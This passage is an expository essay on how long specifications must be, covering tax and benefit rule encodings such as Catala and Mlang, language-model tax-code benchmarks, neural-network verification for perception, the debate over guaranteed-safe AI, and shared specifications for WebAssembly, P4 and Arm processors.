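The security guarantee is a theorem about several machines, and the AI system wrote the code for only one of them, the phone. A proof that the phone keeps its key secret assumes that the home network follows the protocol's description. The guarantee looks like the best case for reviewing specifications, because people could review a page or two instead of a long protocol, but somebody also has to check that the description matches what real home networks do. One such check can serve every phone.

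Goals alone are not an adequate specification either. A phone that refuses every connection meets the goal of keeping all its keys secret. Adding the goal that honest parties eventually connect would exclude that phone, but not one that uses its own protocol, which no existing network would support. The specification has to describe the protocol itself because the phone must work with existing machines.

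Where no such machines exist, the required text can be much shorter. A company that supplies both ends of a connection can state the service and the security goals and let an AI system choose the messages. New protocols can also be easier to specify in full. Bishop and colleagues helped the designers of an experimental optical network specify its new protocol while the design was still under way, and report that writing the specification took relatively little effort.

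## Tax, benefit and billing rules

A payroll department cannot simplify the laws it must apply. Legislatures, ministries and firms decide who pays how much, and most of their amounts, thresholds and exceptions do not follow from any shorter principle. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) gives the example of French military pay, which involves 174 different bonuses and supplements. The state tried three times to modernize the payroll software and had to scrap the new system after some families received a paycheck of 3 cents.

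Tax, benefit and billing calculations are usually easy once the rules are stated. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) counted 1,847 boxes on 26 tax forms. Of these, 1,021 hold raw inputs, and the other 826 follow from earlier boxes by steps such as adding, comparing or looking up a value in a table. The longest chain has 30 steps. A specification for factoring can be short because it can omit the difficult method of finding the factors. Tax forms involve no such method, so rules of this kind are the strongest case for a high minimum specification length.

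*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) distinguishes laws that set out a calculation from laws that only constrain its result and leave the method open. Tax, benefit and billing rules mostly set out a calculation. Parcoursup, the French system for admitting students to higher education, has to meet a constraint on its result, which is that each university must admit at least a certain percentage of students with state scholarships. The constraint takes one sentence to state, but the algorithm that meets it is fairly complex, so a specification could save a lot of reading. Researchers tried to connect Parcoursup's code formally to a high-level description but could not finish because of technical difficulties.

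### A rule with an exception, in prose and in code

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their home leave some of the profit out of their taxable income. Its first paragraphs, in simplified form, amount to this:

- (a) A seller need not report the gain from a home as income if, in the five years before the sale, the seller owned it for at least two years and lived in it for at least two years.
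- (b) The gain left out is at most $250,000.
- (c) If a married couple files jointly and both meet the conditions in (a), the limit in (b) is $500,000.

A program for these rules could read:

```
qualifies(p) = days_owned(p) >= 730 and days_lived_in(p) >= 730
limit = $250,000
exception if joint and qualifies(seller) and qualifies(spouse):
    limit = $500,000
excluded = if qualifies(seller) then min(gain, limit) else $0
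```

A single seller with a gain of $320,000 must report $70,000 of it, while a couple with the same gain who both qualify report nothing. The prose has about 315 characters and the code about 220. The code still needs a routine to count the days within the five-year window, which would make the two nearly equal in length. The code also defines a year as 365 days, a detail missing from the prose because it comes from a separate regulation.

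The code follows the style of Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for laws. Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In most languages a programmer has to reverse this order and test for the special cases first. Catala instead uses *default logic*, a logic in which a rule holds unless an exception applies. Each definition has the form

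`⟨ exceptions | condition :- value ⟩`

and Catala evaluates it as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, the result is that exception's value.
- If two or more apply, the program stops with an error.
- If none applies and the condition holds, the result is the ordinary value.
- If none applies and the condition fails, there is no result.

The error in the second case is useful because it reveals either a programming mistake or two provisions of the law that contradict each other. Default logic hardly shortens the text, but it lets the code follow the order of the statute. When a legislature adds an exception, a programmer can add a few lines next to the new paragraph and leave the existing code unchanged.

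### Checking the code against the law

A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each paragraph followed by its code. Lawyers and programmers write it together. Four two-hour sessions produced about 350 lines, including the legal text, for roughly 15 percent of Section 121. A reviewer of such a file has an advantage over a reviewer of a file system's specification, because an authoritative text already exists and the reviewer only has to judge whether the code translates it faithfully.

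Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students read the code for paragraph (a), a few dozen lines, for ten minutes and then asked questions for fifteen. The researchers had planted an error by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". Seven students said afterwards that they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, and two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after such a short introduction. The result is less encouraging for the proposal to review specifications, since the other five were willing to certify the code despite missing the error. But the students did not know US tax law, and a tax lawyer with some training might do better.

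Experts who worked through the whole law on French family benefits found an error in the official online simulator. Their Catala version covers 27 articles of the social security code in about 1,500 lines, including the articles themselves. Its results matched the simulator's on every case the team could compare. The team then read the simulator's source code, 365 lines of Python, and found that it lacked the rule exempting families in the overseas territories with one child from the income cap. Comparing outputs reveals a missing exception only if someone thinks to test the families it covers.

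French housing benefits are a larger example. According to Merigoux (2022), the laws and regulations fill 106 pages, the Catala code has 7,000 lines, and the document that interleaves them has 285 pages. If the legal text still takes up 106 of those pages, the code takes up the other 179, about 1.7 times as many. The work took 50 hours of pair programming and 120 hours of legal research and other tasks.

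Some of the extra length comes from decisions that the law does not make. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers without access to the official program rebuilt the housing benefit calculation and interviewed the officials who write the rules. They found three types of "micro-choices" that programmers had made without anyone noticing. Legislators also leave some terms open on purpose. Merigoux notes that a citizen can argue for a favorable reading in court, whereas a program applies its designer's reading to everyone. A specification that defined these terms precisely would fix more than the law does. A looser one could let an official or the applicant make the choice and enter it as an input.

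### The French income tax program

France computes every household's income tax with a program in M, a language that the tax administration designed in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reports that the 2018 version has 92,000 lines of M in 48 files. The administration's compiler turns the M rules into 535,000 lines of C. Another 35,000 lines of C, written by hand and never published, run the rules several times with different inputs, originally to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. The Catala paper counts 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 of handwritten C in the same system.

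M has no unbounded loops or recursion, and most of its code assigns values to variables, but it is still hard to review. According to *Catala* (2022), published in the bulletin of the French computing society, only the person who wrote an M expression can tell which article of law it is supposed to implement.

Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko wanted to replace the old compiler, which meant finding out exactly what M programs do. This took more than a year. They began by entering test cases into the administration's online simulator by hand, and later the administration let them read the compiler's source code in its offices. Two of their discoveries show how much a reader of the 92,000 lines would have had to know already:

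- M has a special value for a box that the taxpayer left blank. Blank plus zero is zero, but blank times any number is blank, and a condition that is blank makes the whole expression blank. In the test `CHILDRENCOUNT + 0 > 2`, the zero looks pointless. Without it, a household that left the number of children blank would get a blank tax break instead of the minimum one.
- Rounding adds 0.50005 to a positive number, instead of 0.5, before dropping the decimals. The amount 10.49996 therefore becomes 11, although the nearest whole number is 10.

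A new tax program could omit the blank value, and the unusual rounding probably guards against small errors in binary arithmetic. But a replacement has to compute the same tax for each household as before, so somebody has to find out which results depend on these details. The new compiler, Mlang, gave the correct result on all 476 usable test cases from the administration. It also includes a small language that replaces the secret C code. By the time of the paper, the administration had formally approved the change, and the team expected all French tax returns to go through Mlang within a few years.

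Mlang can also show how much of the program a given household needs. For each choice of inputs and outputs, it removes every instruction that cannot affect the result.

| Inputs | Outputs | Instructions left |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,459 | All 10,411 | 129,683 |
| Those of the simplified public simulator | 11 | 4,172 |
| Marital status and two salaries | Income tax | 553 |

The tax for a couple with only salaries to report depends on less than half a percent of the program's instructions. The program is long because it has to serve everyone, including those with unusual credits or deductions. As with compatibility, each additional group of users can raise the minimum length but never lower it. A government could not shorten the specification by dropping the unusual cases, because the law applies to those households too.

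### Tax rules as facts in the United States

Direct File was a US government program that let some taxpayers file their federal returns online for free. According to Han and colleagues, it took $16 million and more than two years of work. Its developers wrote the tax rules as *facts*. Each fact is either an input or a value derived from other facts, and a general-purpose engine works out the order of calculation. In *Direct File is open source*, alexthemark, the pilot year's technical lead, reports about 700 facts in November 2023, about 1,400 at launch two months later, and 3,030 in the published code.

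In March 2026 the US tax agency, the IRS, released a new Tax Withholding Estimator that uses the same engine, so this notation is now in production. Unplanned Obsolescence's *XML is a Cheap DSL* (2026), by the engineer who led the project, compares the notation with ordinary code. Defining the amount owed as total tax minus total payments takes 12 lines in the notation and one line of JavaScript. The extra lines add nothing to the required behavior, so the length of such a file is a poor guide to the length floor. The engineer prefers the longer form because the engine can show how it calculated any amount, and the final result depends on hundreds of intermediate amounts.

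Some rules that look arbitrary have a shorter description. A person who turned 65 on January 1, 2025 counted as 65 in tax year 2024 for the larger standard deduction, but as 64 for the earned income tax credit, which has an upper age limit for people without qualifying children. For the credit's lower limit of 25, the IRS treats people as reaching an age on the day before their birthday. A program needs separate definitions for these limits, but one sentence covers all three: if a birthday falls on January 1, use whichever age benefits the filer. Before this sentence could replace the definitions, a reviewer would have to check it against every other age limit in the tax code.

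The Direct File team built a page that displayed every question and help text in the program. IRS lawyers reviewed this wording for legal accuracy, so they did not have to review the facts directly. The derived facts still needed other checks. The team wrote 161 complete test returns, about 60 of which came from asking everyone on the team, including designers, to make up a household.

### Properties that take one line

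Although the full rules are long, people can state some useful requirements on them briefly. One is that earning more never leaves a household with less. If *x* and *y* are two incomes and everything else about the household stays the same, then

`if x ≤ y:   x − tax(x) + benefits(x)  ≤  y − tax(y) + benefits(y)`

An automatic solver can search for a pair of incomes that violates this property. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* describes a prototype that encodes the French income tax for such a solver, aiming to check properties of the system as a whole. Testers can also use *metamorphic testing*, which means running a program on two similar households and comparing the results, without knowing the correct tax for either. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) applies this method to tax software that language models write.

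Some laws violate the property by design. From 2014 to 2020, the US tax credit for health insurance premiums ended abruptly at four times the poverty line, a limit Congress then suspended from 2021 through 2025. For a single person in most states, the limit was $49,960 in 2020. Someone with exactly that income had to pay 9.78 percent of it, or $4,886, toward a standard policy, and the credit covered the rest. If the policy cost $12,000, the credit was $7,114, and one more dollar of income eliminated it. A program that correctly calculates the 2020 credit therefore fails the check, and changing the program to pass would make it violate the law.

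Legislators who want to avoid such a cliff may have to add text. French family benefits fall in steps as income rises, and a special rule softens the loss for households just above a threshold. Benefits that each look reasonable alone can also combine to take away most of what a household gains by earning more. IPP's *Housing benefits*, a reform proposal from a French research institute, describes how housing benefit and income support fell at the same time when a household took up part-time work, so the household gained little.

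The lines of an invoice should obviously add up to the total, but even this requirement depends on a decision about rounding. Suppose a shop sells three items at $1.06 each with 8 percent tax. If it rounds the tax on each line, it charges 8 cents three times, or 24 cents. If it computes the tax on the whole $3.18, it charges 25 cents. Someone has to choose between these methods, and a shop that chooses the second has to put the extra cent somewhere for the lines to add up.

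A program that passes these checks can still be badly wrong. A program that charged nobody any tax would pass the check that more income never leaves anyone worse off. An invoice with the wrong price on every line can still add up correctly. Like the statement about members' prices in the discount example, such properties can expose mistakes but cannot replace the rules. A system can also enforce some of these properties while it runs, for instance with a ledger that rejects entries that don't balance.

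### AI systems that compute taxes or translate laws

Since the rules have to be written out, AI could help by writing them. In July 2025 *TaxCalcBench* introduced 51 US tax returns for testing language models, and the best models then calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. In October 2026 Han and colleagues compared direct answers with a procedure in which a model first turns the tax forms and their instructions into a program. The program then runs on practice returns, and the model repairs it where the results are wrong. For the final test they used TaxCalcBench returns, which accountants had written and the models had not seen. The table gives the share of tax year 2025 returns with every box correct.

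| Model | Direct answer, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, repaired as a whole | Program, repaired box by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

The percentages are multiples of 2 for direct answers and 2.5 for programs, so the two were apparently scored on different numbers of returns and are only roughly comparable. Repair did not always help. For tax year 2024, GPT-6's first program got every return right, but repairing it as a whole lowered the score to 86.3 percent.

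A perfect score also leaves much of the program untested, because the test returns exercised only about 73 percent of the branches. Han and colleagues therefore picked 50 boxes at random and had Claude Code compare Opus 5.5's code for each with a reference version. It proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Opus 5.5's code was wrong in six of those seven. In the other, the reference version was wrong, because it used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers where the instructions have $200,000. A person had to read the instructions to find out which version was right, since the counterexample showed only that the two disagreed.

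The generated program has more than 10,000 lines in the language Lean. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program written by hand, has 16,060 lines of C for a similar number of forms. Anyone using the Lean text as a specification would have to read more than half as many lines as the C program has, and the difference in language could explain why the Lean text is shorter. They would also have new text to read each year. OpenTaxSolver grew by 1,946 lines between its 2024 and 2025 versions, of which 1,478 were for three new forms.

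Forms are easier to translate than statutes, because the tax agency has already interpreted the law and put the steps in order. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) collected 591 French legal provisions with their Catala translations, and scored models mainly by how closely their code resembled the human version. They report results on a par with those for other programming languages. But code that closely resembles the human version can still contain serious errors. In one of their examples, a housing benefit rule applies until the end of September 2023, but a model's nearly identical code applied it until the end of December. A reviewer could easily overlook the date, and every calculation that used the rule from October to December could be wrong.

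*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models helped translate US tax law into Prolog, a logic programming language, but that running the Prolog rules detected inconsistencies more reliably than the models did.

Nearly all of these studies judge code by comparing it with other code, a calculator or someone's translation of the same law, any of which may contain the same misreading. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work and instead compares encoded rules with records showing which Korean firms had the legal status of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Such records can expose a shared misreading, but only for the kinds of cases that have already occurred.

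## Perception components

Nobody knows a formal definition that determines, from the pixels alone, which camera images contain a pedestrian. The maker of a self-driving car therefore cannot publish such a definition for its pedestrian detector, whereas a tax agency can publish its rules, however long they are. Yet the detector's task fits in one sentence, "report every pedestrian in the image", and most people can do it with little effort. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) raised this problem for modules that distinguish humans from other objects, and thought that specifying such components was hard and perhaps sometimes impossible. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, takes the same view of perception in general.

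### What a definition would have to settle

Part of the trouble is ordinary vagueness, which a rule book could remove. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This excludes people in wheelchairs, so an engineer might write "person" instead, and then have to decide whether that word covers a child in a pushchair, a cyclist walking beside a bicycle, and a driver leaning out of a parked car. A committee could settle such cases one by one. The rules might be long, but people could write them, as they write tax law.

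Those rules would be about people, but the component receives numbers. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and a specification over pixels has to determine which combinations of them show a person. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a person by legs, torso, arms and head, and points out that each of these words would need its own definition over pixels.

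A definition that settled whether any given image shows a pedestrian would itself be a classifier, though perhaps a slow one, because a computer could evaluate it on each new image. One candidate uses an inverse, as the compression example did: an image shows a pedestrian if a camera pointed at some scene containing a pedestrian would produce that image. A formal version would need a description of all possible scenes, including what bodies and clothes can look like, and an exact model of light and cameras. It would also give wrong answers, because a photograph of a life-size poster can match a photograph of a person pixel for pixel.

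The minimum length of a specification for pedestrian recognition is unknown. A network whose classifications everyone accepted on every image would set an upper bound, but no such network exists. No one can rule out an undiscovered short definition either.

Engineers write requirements that leave the word "pedestrian" undefined, even when they state other conditions exactly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents an emergency braking system whose recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one engineer said it was hard to have precise specifications for every function of a self-driving system. The engineer's team used high-level measures such as safety and traffic comfort.

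### Labelled images

The most common substitute for a definition is a set of images labeled by people with the correct answers. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that this data must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards, including completeness. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also describes training data as an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one.

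A set of labelled images used as a specification is a decision table with most of its rows missing. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, has 10,000 test images. Each image has 3,072 color values with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^3,072 possible images, or about 10^7,398. The test set gives the right answer for 10,000 of them. A person can check any one label at a glance, which is easier than checking a tax rule, but missing kinds of images, such as wheelchair users at night, are much harder to notice.

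Test results extend to other images only if those images come from similar conditions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. They infer that its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is weak here, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. For 95 percent confidence, the car would need about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the conditions may change, for instance if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them.

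### Local robustness

A property called *local robustness* does have an exact formula. For one particular image *x*, it requires that every input within a distance ε of *x* receive the same label:

`for all x': if |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x') = label(x)`

Here *x_i* is the *i*-th color value of the image. If ε is 1/255 of the full range, each value may move up or down by one level. For a CIFAR-10 image this allows up to 3^3,072 variants, or about 10^1,466. Nobody could test them all, so showing that the property holds for every variant requires a proof.

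The formula does not require the label to be correct, so a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies it for every *x* and every ε. Engineers therefore usually apply the formula to test images that the network labels correctly, and the proof then shows that the network gives the same label to the nearby images.

Local robustness also can't hold around every image unless the network gives all images the same label. Changing each color value by at most one level per step can turn any picture into any other in at most 255 steps. If every step preserved the label, a picture of an empty road would have the same label as a picture of a crowd. So somebody has to choose the images around which the formula should hold, which means a reviewer still needs the test set.

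Most changes that matter on a road are much larger than those the formula covers. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many color values by far more than one level. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems about camera movement, but the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter.

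### What verification tools could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Eight teams had taken part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

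The winner's results on some of the image problems show where the difficulty lies.

| Networks | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, with 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A small object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
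| Two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after small changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool settled every problem about the largest network but left many open for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, so size is clearly not the only obstacle. The property in the second row is weaker than it looks because it allows extra boxes, so a detector that reported every kind of object everywhere would satisfy it.

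Training a network to make such proofs easier lowers its accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition labels 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. A tool proved for 66.0 percent of the test images that the label stays correct under changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent.

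The competition does not yet require tools to produce checkable proofs, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal. One tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another, ACT, reported success on all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of those problems had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so the set is a poor test of whether a tool claims false proofs.

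Neural networks can have real behavioral specifications when their inputs have a clear meaning. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could write ten properties about what the networks should advise in different situations. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition.

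### Requirements on the whole vehicle

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system rather than giving the perception component its own specification. Their example requires a car to keep a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving. This requirement does not refer to pixels or pedestrians. However, a car that never moves would satisfy it, and no car can satisfy it if another driver swerves into its path, so a usable version needs more clauses and assumptions about other traffic.

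A proof also needs an *error model*, an assumption about how far the sensors' reports can differ from the truth. Suppose perception reports every person within *r* meters of the car in at most *t* seconds. A car driving at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* stops before it reaches a person standing in the road if

`v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ r`

With *r* = 40 meters, *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 6 meters per second squared, a car at 54 km/h needs 26.25 meters to stop, so it stops in time. At 90 km/h it needs almost 65 meters, which is too far. A controller that never exceeds 68 km/h satisfies the formula, and a machine can check the proof that it does.

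The assumption that perception reports every *person* within 40 meters still leaves "person" undefined. This is progress, because the assumption is about where bodies are in the world, so nobody has to define a person in terms of pixels. But only observation can show whether the assumption is true. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the detection range and the limits on uncertainty and timing depend on the driving scenario, including features such as light, clothing and how much of the person is visible. With five levels of light, four kinds of weather, three kinds of clothing and three degrees of visibility, the error model already has 180 rows, and each row needs its own evidence.

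Assuming that sensors fail independently keeps the model short. If a camera and a radar each independently miss one person in 1,000, both miss the same person only once in a million cases. An engineer in the interview study used similar reasoning to set reasonable requirements for each sensor. But heavy rain can impair both sensors at once, and if every failure had a shared cause, the pair would still miss one person in 1,000, the same rate as either sensor alone.

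Seshia and colleagues recommend assumptions that the car can monitor while it drives, so that a simpler controller can take over when an assumption fails (see the section on enforcement kernels). A car can monitor its own speed and braking but not, directly, whether it has overlooked somebody, although a disagreement between two sensors is a warning.

Engineers can also state exact requirements for what a perception system reports over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for this purpose and discusses the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not classify the pedestrian consistently, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path. A rule that a tracked object must keep its type for at least a second would have exposed this fault.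 This rule is short, but a system that consistently misclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle would satisfy it.

### Simulators and world models as specifications

In a simulator, the true scene is known because somebody chose it. *VERIFAI* uses this to test perception inside a simulated system, against a requirement on the system as a whole. One can also attempt a proof. In one set of competition problems, a *generator*, a network trained to imitate a camera, takes a distance *d* and four numbers *z* that control the surroundings. It draws the road with a vehicle at distance *d*, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The requirement is roughly

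`for all d and z in given ranges: |estimate(generate(d, z)) − d| ≤ δ`

This formula requires the answer to be correct to within δ, which local robustness does not. The winner proved 8 of the 21 problems, refuted 12 and left one open. In a similar set of 60 problems, a generator feeds a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the winner proved 59 of them.

The formula takes one line, but its meaning depends on the generator, a trained network that nobody can review by reading. If the generator's training pictures showed only dry roads, the proof probably gives little assurance about snowy ones. Good predictions on average do not remove this worry. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works on learned models that predict the effects of actions and finds that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions.

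| Substitute | What people have to review | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Thousands of images or more, each quick to check | Every other image |
| Local robustness | One line, and the images it applies to | Whether the labels are right, and larger changes |
| Requirement on the whole vehicle | A few lines, and an error model with perhaps hundreds of entries | Whether real sensors stay within the error model |
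| Learned simulator | One line, and a network that people cannot read | Scenes that the simulator draws wrongly or never draws |

As with the goals of 5G authentication, a reviewer has to read much more than the formal part.

### The dispute over guarantees about the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in critical uses to have quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal has three parts: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification within the model. They allow the specification to use trained networks for concepts that are hard to define. "Never hit a pedestrian" could then be a formula that uses a network to identify pedestrians, and the formula would be only as reliable as that network.

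They expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second, or 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee allows up to a 3.5 percent chance of a violation every hour. If ε is one in a billion, that limit falls to 0.0036 percent. Somebody has to establish ε by observation, which takes an enormous amount of driving for such small values.

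Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false. They add that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a proof has to cover everything that might happen, so its model must be accurate beyond the one path that a single plan follows.

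Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent. Dickson adds that it is hard to confirm that a physical machine matches the one a proof describes.

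Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Such a proof would require simulating human bodies for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology but supports using AI to write verified software.

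A reply posted with Dickson's essay accepts some of the criticism of the boldest claims but objects that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That requirement can be written down because it can refer to a list of forbidden sequences, but it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The guarantee is therefore useful, but much weaker than a guarantee of harmlessness.

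Since 2024, researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for small physical systems. In one set of competition problems from 2026, the property to prove is that a controller keeps a simplified drone, which moves in two dimensions, stable. Two tools settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. The world model is again a small trained network that approximates the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation holds. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models with measurable error, which would address this gap, but it is a research agenda, not a finished system.

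The largest effort to carry out the 2024 proposal has moved toward software. Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government research agency ARIA that was originally meant to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

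In May 2026 the programme's new director published a revised plan. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million went from training models to building verification tools, and that work on applications starts with cybersecurity. Control of physical systems remains a goal. The change of focus fits Dickson's view that formal verification works best on software. The reason for cancelling the specialized team fits the expectation of Dalrymple and colleagues that AI would make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

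## Sharing one large specification among many implementations

A long specification can still save work if many programs have to meet it. People validate the specification once, and a machine checks each program against it. The specification's minimum length stays the same, but reviewers no longer have to read a text that long for every program.

### When a shared specification pays

Let *F* be the one-time cost of writing and validating a specification, *r* the cost of reviewing one implementation's code, and *n* the number of implementations. The specification pays for itself once

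`n > F / r`

Studies of code inspection give a figure for *r*. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, with reviewers catching a little more than half of the defects in code. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Cohen (2006) got the best results below 300 lines an hour.

For TCP, one careful reading of 16,000 lines of code, about the size of the BSD version, takes 80 hours at 200 lines an hour. The formal specification took 11 person-years, or 17,600 hours at 1,600 hours a year. The break-even point is therefore 17,600 / 80 = 220 implementations, or 330 if reviewers read 300 lines an hour. Both figures are probably too high, because much of the project's time went into building tools. A proof also rules out every departure from the specification, whereas a review misses many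 defects.

AI-written code raises *n*. Before Claude ported Bun in 11 days, few teams would have considered such a rewrite. A manufacturer that regenerates the software for each of its 12 devices twice a year would have 120 implementations to review after five years. A specification that takes 17,600 hours still would not break even, but one that takes 5,000 hours would do so after 63 implementations. AI can also lower *F* by drafting the specification. If AI helps people review code faster, however, *r* falls and the break-even point rises.

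Each implementation also contains some code that the proof does not cover, such as the layer that connects it to the operating system. If reviewing this code takes *s* hours, the condition becomes

`n > F / (r − s)`

With *s* = 20 hours, the manufacturer needs 84 implementations instead of 63.

If all its devices should behave identically, the manufacturer can instead use a clean implementation as the specification, which requires one review rather than 120. A separate specification makes more sense if the implementations must be free to differ. Processors from different makers, for example, may differ in many details that software should not rely on.

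### Languages and processors with shared specifications

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level code format that web browsers run. Its standard has included a complete formal specification from the start. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) explains that anyone adding a feature had to write every rule twice, once as a formula and once as step-by-step prose, and researchers then translated the formulas by hand for proof assistants. SpecTec is a language and tool that generates all three versions from one source. It can also execute the rules, which pass all the applicable tests in the Wasm test suite.

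While building SpecTec, its developers found many bugs in the handwritten prose. The tests covered only executing programs, because the tool still used an older interpreter to decode and validate them. The Wasm group voted to adopt SpecTec in March 2025. WebAssembly (2025) announced version 3.0, the first edition produced with SpecTec, that September. Most major browsers were already shipping that version by then.

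Unlike Wasm, P4, a language for programming network switches, did not start with a precise standard. Its official specification is 190 pages of informal prose, which describes the conditional statement as working the way it does in many other languages. *P4-SpecTec* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) turned this document into 28,862 lines of precise rules. P4's reference compiler has 300,000 lines of C++, but it also does work that the rules leave out. The rules run as a type checker and an interpreter, so they are close to being a clean implementation themselves.

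The work led to nine corrections to the official P4 text and exposed 15 confirmed bugs in the compiler and its test tools. In one case, the text did not always allow an automatic conversion of values passed to functions, but 98 of the compiler's test programs relied on it, so the P4 working group changed the text. In 2026 the group adopted the new tool on several conditions, including that the group maintain both versions of the specification for a period.

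Arm designs processors and licenses its instruction set to other chip makers. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, reports that the documents for two of its processor families had over 6,000 pages, including more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode. Reading the pseudocode once at 200 lines an hour would take 250 hours. Arm spent five years making this pseudocode executable. The initial cleanup changed about 12 percent of the lines, though few of the errors would have confused a human reader.

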